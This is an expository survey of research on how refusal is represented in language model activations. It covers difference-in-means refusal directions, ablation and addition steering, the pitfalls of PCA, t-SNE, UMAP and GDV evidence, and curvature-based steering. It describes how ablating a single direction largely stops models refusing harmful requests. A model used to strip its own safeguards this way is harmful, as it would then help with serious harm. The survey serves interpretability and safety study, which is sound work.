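# Nonlinear structure of refusal in language models and steering by rotation

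## Refusal, activations and what "linear" means

A chat model refuses when it declines to carry out a request. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but trained models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones (over-refusal). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that one direction in a model's internal state largely controls whether it refuses. In this account, refusal depends on how far the internal state lies along one straight line. Other researchers have since described refusal in terms of clusters, curved surfaces and several directions, and some have built methods that rotate the internal state instead of pushing it along one direction.

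Whether refusal is "linear" matters in practice. Many monitors use a flat boundary in a model's activations to detect harmful requests, and many methods strengthen or weaken refusal without retraining by shifting activations in a straight line. But "linear" has several meanings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Layers, activations and norms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is a constant of the model: 2,048 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 3,072 for its 3B sibling. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is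 already there. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, write one layer in essentially this form:

h_mid = h + Attention(Norm(h of this token and all earlier ones))

h_next = h_mid + MLP(Norm(h_mid))

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The vector it holds for one token at one layer is an activation. Since the updates accumulate, later layers can use what earlier ones added. *Talking Heads* found that in two language models, some layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them. After the last layer, the model turns the activation of the latest token into a score for every possible next token. A typical refusal begins as a high score for words such as "I'm sorry", and researchers look for its cause in the activations.

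An activation is also a point in a space with d dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. The arrow has a length, the norm, equal to √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²), and a direction, which is what remains after one divides the activation by its norm. The two play different parts in the computation because of the step marked Norm. In Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 that step is RMSNorm (root mean square normalization), and it precedes every attention and MLP block:

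RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h)

Here g is a list of d learned weights and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. For example, the two-entry activation (3, 4) has a root mean square of √12.5, about 3.54, and dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13). The activation (30, 40) is ten times as long and gives the same result. After the division, every activation has length √d and so lies on a sphere. The weights g then stretch that sphere into an ellipsoid that is the same for all inputs, as a lemma in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced the operation, conjectures that normalization works because of this insensitivity to scale.

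So the blocks receive an activation's direction but not its length. Vu and Nguyen take this as a reason to steer by rotation, which changes the direction and keeps the length fixed. Length still matters when steering by addition, because the residual stream carries the unnormalized vector, and adding the same vector turns a long activation less than a short one. For example, adding a vector of length 10 at a right angle to an activation of length 20 changes its direction by about 27 degrees. If the activation has length 200, the change is about 3 degrees. Vu and Nguyen found that activation lengths in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tend to grow from layer to layer, so the same added vector can turn an activation sharply in early layers and very little in late ones.

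### Finding a direction and acting on it

The standard way to find a direction is difference-in-means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the activation at a chosen layer and token (usually near the end of the prompt), and averages each set. With μ for the harmful mean and ν for the harmless mean,

r = μ − ν

is the refusal direction, and r̂ = r / ‖r‖ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The dot product r̂ · h, the sum of the products of matching entries, gives the component of an activation along it: how far the activation extends that way.

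This formula does not use the model's replies. The vector is called the "refusal direction" because of the effect it has when researchers use it, but two papers can use that name for different vectors. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, defines the direction as running from prompts the model did not refuse toward prompts it refused, whatever their content.

Addition pushes every activation the same distance the same way:

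h′ = h + α r̂

A positive α moves the activation towards the harmful side, which tends to produce refusal; a negative α moves it the other way. Ablation removes the component along the direction altogether:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

In two dimensions, let r̂ be (1, 0) and consider the activations (3, 4) and (−1, 4). Addition with α = 2 moves both right by 2, to (5, 4) and (1, 4), so the difference between them is unchanged. Ablation moves the first left by 3 and the second right by 1, so both end up at (0, 4) and any information that distinguished them along r̂ is lost.

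Addition requires choosing α, and Vu and Nguyen stress how easily a poor choice makes the output incoherent. Ablation has no such setting, so its strength can't be adjusted. Zero is also not necessarily a neutral value. If harmless prompts have an average component of, say, −6 along r̂, ablation changes their component to zero too, which is not a normal value for harmless prompts.

### The single-direction result

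Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors at many layers and at several tokens near the end of the prompt, then selected the one that performed best on separate validation prompts. They ablated this vector's direction on harmful prompts to test whether refusal depends on it, and added the vector on harmless prompts to test whether it is enough to produce refusal.

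As the single-direction account predicts, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the direction was ablated, and refused even innocuous ones when it was added. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a correlation would be. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the formation of a representation (a property can be decoded from the activations) from its use (the rest of the model relies on it to produce the output). A classifier that reads harmfulness from activations is evidence only of formation. The ablation and addition experiments are evidence of use, because changing the activations changed the replies.

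It is less clear how much the result establishes about the shape of refusal. Arditi and colleagues list as a limitation that they do not know what the direction means. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept that both interventions work, but object that "a single refusal direction" names two different mathematical objects. The addition test used the vector at its original length, so both its length and its direction mattered, while the ablation test used only the line along which it points. They also argue that the combined conclusion is stronger than either test supports.

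A direction that is enough to control refusal also need not be the only one that can. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, looked for the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls a behaviour. For refusals that come from safety training, one dimension was enough, in agreement with the 2024 result, but several distinct directions gave comparable control. For refusal in general contexts, even five dimensions did not capture all the variation that steering could produce. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found geometrically distinct directions for 11 sets of refusals, which ranged from safety refusals to cases where the model lacks a capability or the request is underspecified. Steering along any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

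### Three claims under one word

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in 2 new papers in 2022 and in 447 in 2025, by the count of Lee and colleagues, who found that a large share of them invoke it to justify linear tools without testing it. Applied to refusal, "linear" can mean at least three things:

- Separability: a flat boundary divides the activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. Formally, there is a vector w and a number b such that w · h + b is positive for every harmful prompt and zero or negative for every harmless one.
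- Straight variation: within each group, activations differ along straight directions. A given change to the prompt, such as a change of topic, shifts the activation by the same vector wherever it starts, and the straight line between two members of a group stays among activations typical of that group.
- Linear control: addition or ablation along a fixed direction is enough to turn refusal on and off.

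A toy example shows that two groups of activations can be linearly separable even when they vary along a curve. Each activation has two entries and lies on a circle of radius 1. Harmful prompts occupy an arc on the right, from 60 degrees below the horizontal axis to 60 degrees above it, and harmless prompts occupy the mirror-image arc on the left. The vertical line through the centre separates the groups without error because every harmful point has a horizontal coordinate of at least 0.5 and every harmless point has one of at most −0.5.

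Followed from its lower end, the harmful arc starts towards the upper right and finishes towards the upper left. It turns through 120 degrees, so no single direction describes how harmful prompts differ from each other. The midpoint between the arc's two ends is (0.5, 0), half a radius inside the circle, where no prompt produces an activation. A classifier's accuracy would not reveal this structure, even at 100%.

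Steering by adding a vector can move points off the circle. If prompts are spread evenly, the means of the two arcs lie at about (0.83, 0) and (−0.83, 0), so difference-in-means gives a horizontal vector of length 1.65. Adding it to the harmless point (−1, 0) gives (0.65, 0), and adding it to the harmless point (−0.5, 0.87) gives (1.15, 0.87), which has norm 1.44. Both results are on the harmful side but off the circle. If later layers respond only to the side of the boundary, addition controls refusal perfectly and the curve can't be detected from the model's behaviour. If later layers work well only for points near the circle, the same addition might trigger refusal but also garble the text. Researchers who steer models therefore also track perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, because a sharp rise often signals broken output.

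*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A circle lies in a plane, so it counts as linear if "linear" means only that a feature occupies a low-dimensional subspace, and as nonlinear if it means that a feature is a single direction. These examples refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, but they don't show how models represent refusal.

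Lee and colleagues make similar distinctions in general terms. They take three senses of "linear" from earlier work: related pairs of inputs share a subspace, a linear readout can measure the concept, and a steering vector can change it. They add separability as a fourth. Simple algebra connects some of these senses. If one measures a feature as v · h and then adds αv to the activation h, the measured value rises by α‖v‖² in any model, but the model's reply may not change accordingly. A trained classifier learns its own weight vector w, which need not point in the same direction as v. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a study of models that encode images and text, also warns that classes can be linearly separable without offering consistent directions for manipulation.

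Research on refusal has sometimes conflated these claims. In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) concluded that refusal is nonlinear, contrary to the single-direction account, because nonlinear maps of the activations separated harmful and harmless prompts into clearer clusters than a linear map did. Their evidence is about how activations group, while the 2024 evidence is about the effects of changing them. The two findings can both be correct, because linear control can work whatever shape the clusters have.

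As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose tying each claim to one model, one location in it, one exact feature and one set of test inputs, and stating whether the claim is about formation or use. Their best example of why the exact feature matters is a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations could identify whether a disc was black or white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "my disc" and "your disc", accuracy reached 99%. The board state had looked nonlinear only because the original labels did not match how the model encoded it.

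### Harmful, represented as harmful, refused

Choosing labels for refusal requires just as much care, because three properties of a prompt usually occur together but don't have to. People or the source dataset may judge the prompt harmful, the model may represent it as harmful, meaning that its activation resembles those of other harmful prompts, and the model may refuse it. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process is harmless, but an over-cautious model might refuse it. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training, may get an answer to a harmful request, and the answer alone does not show whether the model represented the request as harmful.

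Difference-in-means on ordinary data cannot distinguish harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues kept harmful validation prompts only if the model refused them, and harmless ones only if it did not. This filter is sensible for a study of refusal, since there is no refusal to remove when the model already answers a prompt. But it also makes harmfulness and refusal coincide perfectly in the filtered prompts, so a vector that separates the two groups could encode either property or a blend.

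To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, a study needs harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both, along with refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, and concluded in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models encode the two properties separately.

Zhao and colleagues count a reply as a refusal when it contains stock phrases such as "Sorry". A reader of their post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked whether this amounts to truly declining. One of the researchers answered that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, meaning that steering along it produces refusal words, and that whether models have a higher-level concept of declining to answer is an open question. Under this definition, a reply that apologizes and then helps counts as a refusal,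 but one that redirects the user to something safer without apologizing does not.

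## Maps of activations made with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

An activation has too many entries to plot directly, so researchers reduce each one to two or three numbers and draw a scatter plot, or map, to see how harmful and harmless prompts lie relative to each other. Hildebrandt and colleagues made such maps with one linear method, PCA, and two nonlinear ones, t-SNE and UMAP. Their claim that refusal is nonlinear is based on differences between the maps, so evaluating it requires knowing what each method preserves and distorts.

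### What the methods preserve and distort

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most. Each further direction is the one of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A two-dimensional PCA map plots each activation's components along the first two directions. Each map coordinate is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so if a line separates two groups on the map, a flat boundary separates them in the full space.

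Groups that overlap on a PCA map may still be separable in the full space, because PCA ignores labels and keeps the directions of greatest variance, whatever causes it. In their review of mapping methods, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) plotted 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs that a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two components captured only 6.6% of the variance. On their PCA map of human genomes, some groups that overlapped in the first two components separated along the third. Harmful and harmless prompts could likewise overlap on a PCA map because topic or length varies more than harmfulness, even if a flat boundary in the full space separates them perfectly.

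The purpose of t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) is to keep neighbours together. For activations x_i and x_j, it computes a neighbour probability:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

The sum runs over all points except i. The algorithm chooses the width σ_i separately for each point, so that points in crowded and sparse regions have the same effective number of neighbours. It makes neighbour probabilities on the map proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²), where y_i and y_j are map positions, and moves the points until these probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. Because the algorithm matches neighbour probabilities, the gap between two clusters on the map is a poor guide to the original distance between them.

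*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE map unchanged. Each exponential in the formula gains the factor exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels between numerator and denominator. Suppose squared distances are 1 within groups and 9 between them. Adding 1,000 gives 1,001 and 1,009, which correspond to distances of 31.6 and 31.8. The points are then almost equally far apart, but t-SNE can still draw the same clean clusters.

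Such data are easy to construct in high dimensions by giving each point its own extra dimension, in which every other point is at zero. Activations could come close to this if much of each one encodes content specific to its prompt.

Bergam and colleagues formalize this observation in a theorem about the silhouette score, which is based on (b − a) / max(a, b) for each point, where a is the point's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. For any clustered dataset and any factor between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is smaller by that factor and whose possible t-SNE maps are identical. These constructions preserve the order of the distances, so neighbours on the map are real neighbours, but the viewer can't tell from the map how strongly the groups differ.

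UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) also starts from a graph of nearest neighbours. Both methods behave like physical systems in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. The attraction is stronger in UMAP, and according to de Bodt and colleagues this makes its clusters more compact. They warn that these methods can exaggerate the separation between groups. For example, a person with parents from two continents may appear inside one continent's cluster instead of between the two. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* adds that these methods can fail to capture differences in density and can suggest trajectories that do not exist.

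Results can also change from run to run. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) found that UMAP maps of GPT-2's activations were very stable, but distant outliers in some maps of LLaMa's activations squeezed the main cluster into a small area. A full day of adjusting the settings did not fully fix this.

### Scoring separation with the GDV

To compare maps by number, Hildebrandt and colleagues used the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV). The calculation first rescales each coordinate separately, with the mean and standard deviation taken over all points:

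s = ½ · (x − mean) / (standard deviation)

It then compares average distances:

GDV = (1/√D) · [mean distance within groups − mean distance between groups]

D is the number of coordinates. With more than two groups, the formula averages the within-group distance over all groups and the between-group distance over all pairs of groups. Completely overlapping groups score about 0. Two groups of equal size score −1 if each shrinks to a single point and the two points differ in every coordinate.

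A two-dimensional map might place two harmless prompts at (0, 0) and (0, 2) and two harmful ones at (10, 0) and (10, 2). The horizontal coordinate has mean 5 and standard deviation 5, and the vertical coordinate has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. After rescaling, the four points are the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The distance within each group is 1. The four distances between groups are 1, 1, 1.41 and 1.41, with a mean of 1.21. The GDV is (1 − 1.21) / 1.41, or −0.15.

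That is a poor score for two groups with a wide gap between them, and a wider gap would not improve it, because the rescaling removes the gap's size. Rotating the map by 45 degrees changes the score, even though it leaves every distance on the map the same. The harmless points move to (0, 0) and (−1.41, 1.41), and the harmful ones to (7.07, 7.07) and (5.66, 8.49). Both coordinates then have a standard deviation of 3.61, so the rescaling divides every distance by 7.21. The distance within groups becomes 0.28, the mean distance between groups becomes 1.40, and the GDV becomes −0.79.

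*How deep is deep enough?* (Schilling, Metzner and colleagues, 2018) introduced the GDV to measure how well classes separate in a network's layer "without projecting the data", since t-SNE maps in particular depend heavily on their settings. The paper lists shifting the data, rescaling them and reordering the coordinates as changes that leave the score unaffected, but it does not list rotation. Two of the researchers, Achim Schilling and Patrick Krauss, later co-wrote the refusal study, which applied the score to projected data.

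### Six models, layer by layer

Hildebrandt and colleagues studied two models each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families, with about half a billion to three billion parameters. Their harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 examples for training models to follow instructions. Their harmful prompts came from a set that other researchers had written to test attacks on chat models. They ran equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts through each model and stored the activation at the last token of the prompt, once after the attention block and once after the MLP block of every layer. Then they reduced the activations with each method and computed the GDV of the results.

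The table gives the best score for each model and method, with the layer where it occurred.

| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | −0.45 (layer 12) | −0.62 (layer 9) | −0.69 (layer 16) |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | −0.51 (layer 24) | −0.60 (layer 11) | −0.80 (layer 15) |
| Qwen2-0.5B (24 layers) | −0.46 (layer 1) | −0.73 (layer 5) | −0.87 (layer 5) |
| Qwen2-1.5B (28 layers) | −0.44 (layer 4) | −0.71 (layer 2) | −0.89 (layer 18) |
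| Bloom-560M (24 layers) | −0.41 (layer 5) | −0.60 (layer 23) | −0.65 (layer 22) |
| Bloom-3B (30 layers) | −0.40 (layer 6) | −0.63 (layer 28) | −0.66 (layer 25) |

UMAP separates harmful from harmless prompts most clearly in all six models, and PCA least clearly. In the UMAP map of Qwen2-1.5B at layer 18, the two kinds of prompt form compact clusters far apart. At layer 11 of the same model, the harmful prompts split into sub-clusters, which Hildebrandt and colleagues tentatively interpret as finer divisions of harmfulness. In the Bloom models, UMAP produces sub-clusters among the harmless prompts instead.

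The sub-clusters of harmful prompts could reflect the kind of harm, or just the words in the request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that refusal directions group by category, with those for safety and content policy closer to each other than to those for missing capabilities or underspecified requests. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum post on models with about 9 billion parameters, reports two nearly orthogonal directions that control refusal for two categories of harm. One of these directions mostly encodes vocabulary. Ordinary variety among prompts can also split a cluster, as the harmless sub-clusters in Bloom show. Labelling each prompt by topic and checking the groups in the full activation space would help to distinguish these causes.

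The families also differed in where along the stack of layers the two groups separated. Hildebrandt and colleagues read these profiles mainly from the PCA maps:

- In Qwen2, separation appears within the first few layers. Later layers concentrate it along the first principal component, and the harmful prompts draw closer together while the distance between the groups stays stable.
- In Bloom, the groups differ along the first component from the start, and separation peaks at the fifth or sixth layer. After that the groups spread out and move closer to each other.
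- In Llama, early layers mix the two groups and deeper layers separate them. The 3B model ends with a compact harmful cluster and widely scattered harmless prompts, while the 1B model keeps them more mixed.

*The Geometry of Refusal* (2026) used a different measurement on larger models, and its results are partly consistent with these. It compared the hidden states for safe and harmful inputs and found almost no divergence in Llama-3.1 for 95% of its depth, but a large shift in Qwen-2.5 at about 40% of its depth.

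The profile depends on the mapping method, though. In Bloom-3B, the prompts separate best at layer 6 of 30 with PCA, but at layer 28 with t-SNE and layer 25 with UMAP. In Qwen2-1.5B, they separate best at layer 4 with PCA and layer 18 with UMAP. A statement such as "Bloom separates harmful prompts early" is therefore incomplete without the method. Hildebrandt and colleagues attribute the differences between model families to architecture, but the families also differ in training data and instruction tuning, and these causes can't be separated with two models per family.

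### Clearer clusters and the inference to "nonlinear"

Clearer clusters on t-SNE and UMAP maps don't by themselves imply nonlinear structure, because these methods also produce clear clusters when the difference between two groups is perfectly linear. For example, if two bell-shaped clouds of points in many dimensions are identical except for their centres, they differ along one straight line, and a flat boundary separates them as well as any boundary can. Bergam and colleagues ran t-SNE on a mixture of two high-dimensional bell-shaped clouds and got two distinct clusters.

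The same pattern occurs in biology. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, mapped gene activity in single cells and computed silhouette scores for known cell types. The scores were more than 0.3 higher on t-SNE and UMAP maps than on PCA maps, and much higher than in the original data. A map can therefore make groups look more distinct than they are in the original data.

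The GDV also puts PCA at a disadvantage because of how its maps are oriented. PCA chooses its axes so that the two coordinates are uncorrelated, as in the unturned version of the four-point example. A t-SNE or UMAP map has an arbitrary orientation, and its clusters score much better if they happen to lie diagonally. The effect is extreme with only two points per group, but it persists in large samples. Suppose a two-dimensional PCA map separates the groups perfectly along its first coordinate, while the second has a bell-shaped spread unrelated to harmfulness. The GDV is then about −0.45, however wide the gap between the groups. The six PCA scores lie between −0.40 and −0.51, which is roughly what one would expect if the maps had two dimensions and a single straight direction separated the groups cleanly.

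Each published score is also the best over all layers. Qwen2-1.5B has two recorded activations per layer, so each method produces 56 maps, and picking the lowest GDV among them favours a method whose scores fluctuate more. The three methods' best maps never come from the same place in a model, so the table does not compare PCA and UMAP on the same activations. Comparing the methods at each layer, and averaging over repeated runs of t-SNE and UMAP, would avoid both problems.

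The clusters on these maps can still be real. Lause and colleagues defend t-SNE and UMAP maps against critics who call them arbitrary. In their data, more than 90% of cells could be classified correctly from their neighbours on the map, although the map kept fewer than 40% of each cell's original neighbours. They endorse using such maps to form hypotheses but advise against using them for quantitative analysis, as do de Bodt and colleagues. For refusal, the maps are therefore good evidence that prompts from the two datasets occupy different neighbourhoods in activation space, but they don't show whether the boundary between those neighbourhoods is flat or curved.

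Later papers have nonetheless cited or drawn such maps as evidence for opposite conclusions. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) credits Hildebrandt and colleagues with showing that refusal activations form "a complex manifold". *The Geometry of Refusal* says that two separate clusters on a PCA map of Llama-3.1-8B confirm that refusal lies along a single axis. Because PCA can't create a gap between clusters, that map supports linear separability, but it doesn't support the stronger claim of a single axis.

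### What the labels and the wording measure

Even a perfect score would not show whether the clusters reflect harmfulness or refusal, because Hildebrandt and colleagues labelled each prompt by its source dataset, not by whether the model refused it. These labels are closer to harmfulness than to refusal, and they also capture any other differences between the datasets. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found only weak similarity between harmfulness directions and directions related to refusal, and the harmfulness directions separated prompts more consistently when attacks extended over several turns.

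One such difference is style. Alpaca contains questions, editing tasks and requests for lists, while the harmful set consists largely of short commands to write or explain something. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared three forms of each prompt in 108 matched sets and found that activations separated the forms even at layer 1. A difference-in-means direction did not separate refused from answered prompts with an AUC above 0.95 until layer 31, and its AUC was at least 0.996 in layers 50 to 55. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one.) Qwen2-0.5B had its best PCA score at its first layer, and wording is an obvious possible explanation.

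An informal experiment posted on an AI safety forum tested the effect of grammatical register. Its author wrote 20 matched quadruplets that crossed harmful and neutral content with commands and statements. For example, one quadruplet contains a request for a tutorial on making a bomb, the same request for a candle, and a statement about how people make each object. The author measured all 80 texts along a "refusal" direction in nine models, from DistilGPT-2 with 82 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B. Register explained far more of the variation than content. The mean partial η², the share of variance a factor explains after the other factors' contributions are set aside, was 0.64 for register and 0.08 for content. The neutral version scored higher than the harmful one in 77% of the quadruplets.

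The author then derived a new direction from harmful and neutral commands only, so that register could not influence the differences used to find it. Along this direction, register still accounted for 0.61 and content for less than 0.01.

This result shows how easily a contrast between two sets of texts can pick up grammar when the texts aren't controlled for it, but it does not show that chat models decide what to refuse by grammar. The original direction came from 15 pairs of reply phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", instead of harmful and harmless prompts, and the author averaged activations over all tokens. Some of the nine models had no safety training and rarely refused anything.

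*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), however, found that harmfulness predicted actual refusals more strongly than alarming words did, with regression coefficients of 5.1 and 2.2. It varied the two independently, using 120 prompts per combination. Alarming words still had an effect, so a study of harmfulness needs to control for them.

### Controls that would settle the question

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) did this alongside its UMAP maps, requiring its classifiers to predict the real labels better than randomly permuted ones. For the refusal maps, a single shuffle would be too easy a test. Standard t-SNE and UMAP don't use the labels, so shuffling the labels would bring the GDV to about zero even if the original map exaggerated the gap. Repeating the search over all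 layers after each shuffle is more informative, because it shows how extreme the best score gets by chance.

Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same structure and nearly the same words would control for differences in style. Researchers should also record whether the model refuses each prompt. As a further check, they could map two harmless datasets that differ only in style. If UMAP separates those as cleanly as it separates harmful from harmless prompts, a high separation score is not evidence that the map reflects harmfulness.

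Scoring the full activations, as Schilling and colleagues intended, would avoid the distortions of the map. But distances in high dimensions tend to become similar, so real groups can score poorly. A useful benchmark would be artificial data with the same spread as the activations but a purely linear difference between the groups. UMAP's advantage would suggest nonlinear structure only if it were larger on the activations than on this benchmark.

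*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, by Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), comes closest to meeting these requirements. They built 213 quadruplets of requests. Each contains one request that a model should refuse for safety, one that it should refuse because it can't know the answer, and a closely worded harmless or answerable partner for each. They kept a quadruplet only if all six models refused the first two requests and answered both partners. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each in its original form and after further refusal training.

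Son and colleagues worked in the full activation space at the last prompt token. They subtracted each partner's activation from that of the refused request and averaged the differences for each type of refusal. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A probe for refusal in general scored about 0.45 AUC above its shuffled-label baseline, while a probe for the type of refusal scored only about 0.11 above its own. The two types therefore share a large direction, with a smaller part specific to each, even when the wording is matched and the refusals are real.

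Matching also made the task harder. Probes distinguished safety refusals from their harmless partners with 82 to 86% accuracy at that layer, whereas the UMAP map of Qwen2-1.5B showed near-perfect clusters. The models and measures differ, so the gap could have several causes, but we would expect such a gap if style helps to separate unmatched datasets. The study did not compare linear with nonlinear maps. It also kept only prompts that produced the intended behavior, so harmfulness and refusal still coincide within its safety pairs. No study seems to have compared PCA, t-SNE and UMAP with all of these controls yet.

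## Curvature measured in the activation space

Researchers can also look for curvature in the full activations, without drawing a map. The usual method compares the straight-line distance between two activations with the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest path along the surface near which the activations lie. The two distances are equal on a flat surface without holes, while the geodesic distance is longer on a curved surface.

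### The geodesic ratio

Nobody knows the surface in advance, so the method approximates it with a graph, as *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (2023) explains:

1. Link each activation to its k nearest neighbours, and give each link the straight-line distance between its ends.
2. Find the shortest path through the links from one activation to another, usually with Dijkstra's algorithm.

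The geodesic ratio is the length of this path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends.

A half circle of radius r has length πr, and the straight line between its ends has length 2r. The ratio is π/2, or about 1.57, whatever the radius, so it measures how much the path bends in total. A quarter circle of the same radius bends equally sharply but has a ratio of only 1.11, so an average ratio depends on which pairs of points a researcher samples.

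The ratio also depends on how many neighbours each point links to. Suppose seven points lie along the half circle at intervals of 30 degrees. If each point links only to the next one on either side, the path has six links of length 0.52r and the ratio is 1.55, close to the true value. If links reach points 90 degrees away, the shortest path has only two links of length 1.41r and the ratio falls to 1.41. With too few neighbours, however, the estimates become noisy or the graph splits into disconnected pieces, according to *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023).

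*Rehabilitating Isomap* (2020) proves that distances on such graphs converge to the true geodesic distances as samples become dense, provided that the points lie exactly on a connected surface. This guarantee does not hold for noisy points. In simulations from *Spectral Connectivity Analysis* (2008), noisy points created shortcuts between distant parts of a curve, which sometimes cut the measured distance by about 75%, and larger samples made the problem worse.

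Flat data can also produce a ratio above 1. *Parallel Transport Unfolding* (2018) attributes this to paths zigzagging between sparse points or detouring around holes in the data. In a flat square grid where each point links only to the points directly above, below, left and right, the path between opposite corners follows the grid lines and the ratio is 1.41. In a 16-dimensional grid of the same kind, it is 4.

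A high ratio is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Zhao (2026), in *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations*, measured average ratios of 1.82 to 1.85 in four sentence-embedding models, using 30 neighbours. Those values exceed the ratio for a half circle, and Zhao takes ratios above 1 as a sign of non-Euclidean structure. But the ratio fell as the number of neighbours rose, and it was almost identical across the four models, although they differ considerably. Sparse sampling could explain both facts. To know how much of the ratio is due to curvature, a reader would need to compare it with the ratio for flat random data of the same size.

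### Distortion in Curveball Steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, measured a geodesic ratio in two chat models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, and built a steering method to follow the curvature. They studied eight concepts, which did not include refusal or harmfulness. Four were behaviours tested with multiple-choice questions: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown). The other four were tones of writing: humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness.

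Instead of a neighbour graph, Raval and colleagues used variational autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each activation into a short code z and has a decoder f that reconstructs the activation from the code. A path between two codes becomes, through the decoder, a path through activation space. The method calculates the length of that path from the decoder's derivatives and adjusts the path to make it as short as possible. It averages over several decoders, which makes paths longer where the decoders disagree. The distortion ratio is then

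R = (length of the shortest path) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

averaged over 500 random pairs.

The paper plots the distribution of R for the four behaviours but does not report averages. Many pairs have an R well above 1, and the distributions differ between concepts. Raval and colleagues conclude that these activation spaces are not linear.

This conclusion does not follow, because R divides a length in activation space by a length in code space. If a decoder copies each entry of the code into the activation and multiplies it by 3, every path becomes three times as long, so R is 3 for every pair even though the activations are flat. If the decoder stretches one axis by 3 and leaves another unchanged, R varies between 1 and 3, and the activations are still flat. Dividing by ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖, the straight-line distance between the decoded activations, would fix this problem. The differences between concepts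 could also reflect how each set of autoencoders scaled its codes.

### Steering through a feature space

The steering method uses kernel PCA, which applies PCA to an expanded list of features instead of to the activations themselves. It compares two activations with a polynomial kernel:

k(x, y) = (x · y + γ)^p, with p equal to 2 or 3

When activations have two entries and the kernel uses p = 2 and γ = 1, it equals the dot product of two longer vectors, each with the entries x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂, √2·x₁, √2·x₂ and 1. On a circle around the origin, x₁² + x₂² is constant, which is a linear equation in the entries of the longer vector, so a linear method can capture the circle. The kernel gives the dot product without computing the longer vectors.

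Raval and colleagues kept 20 kernel PCA coordinates, written φ(h) for an activation h. They subtracted one class's mean from the other's in these coordinates and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction ẑ. For every generated token, the method calculates φ(h), adds αẑ and converts the result back into an activation.

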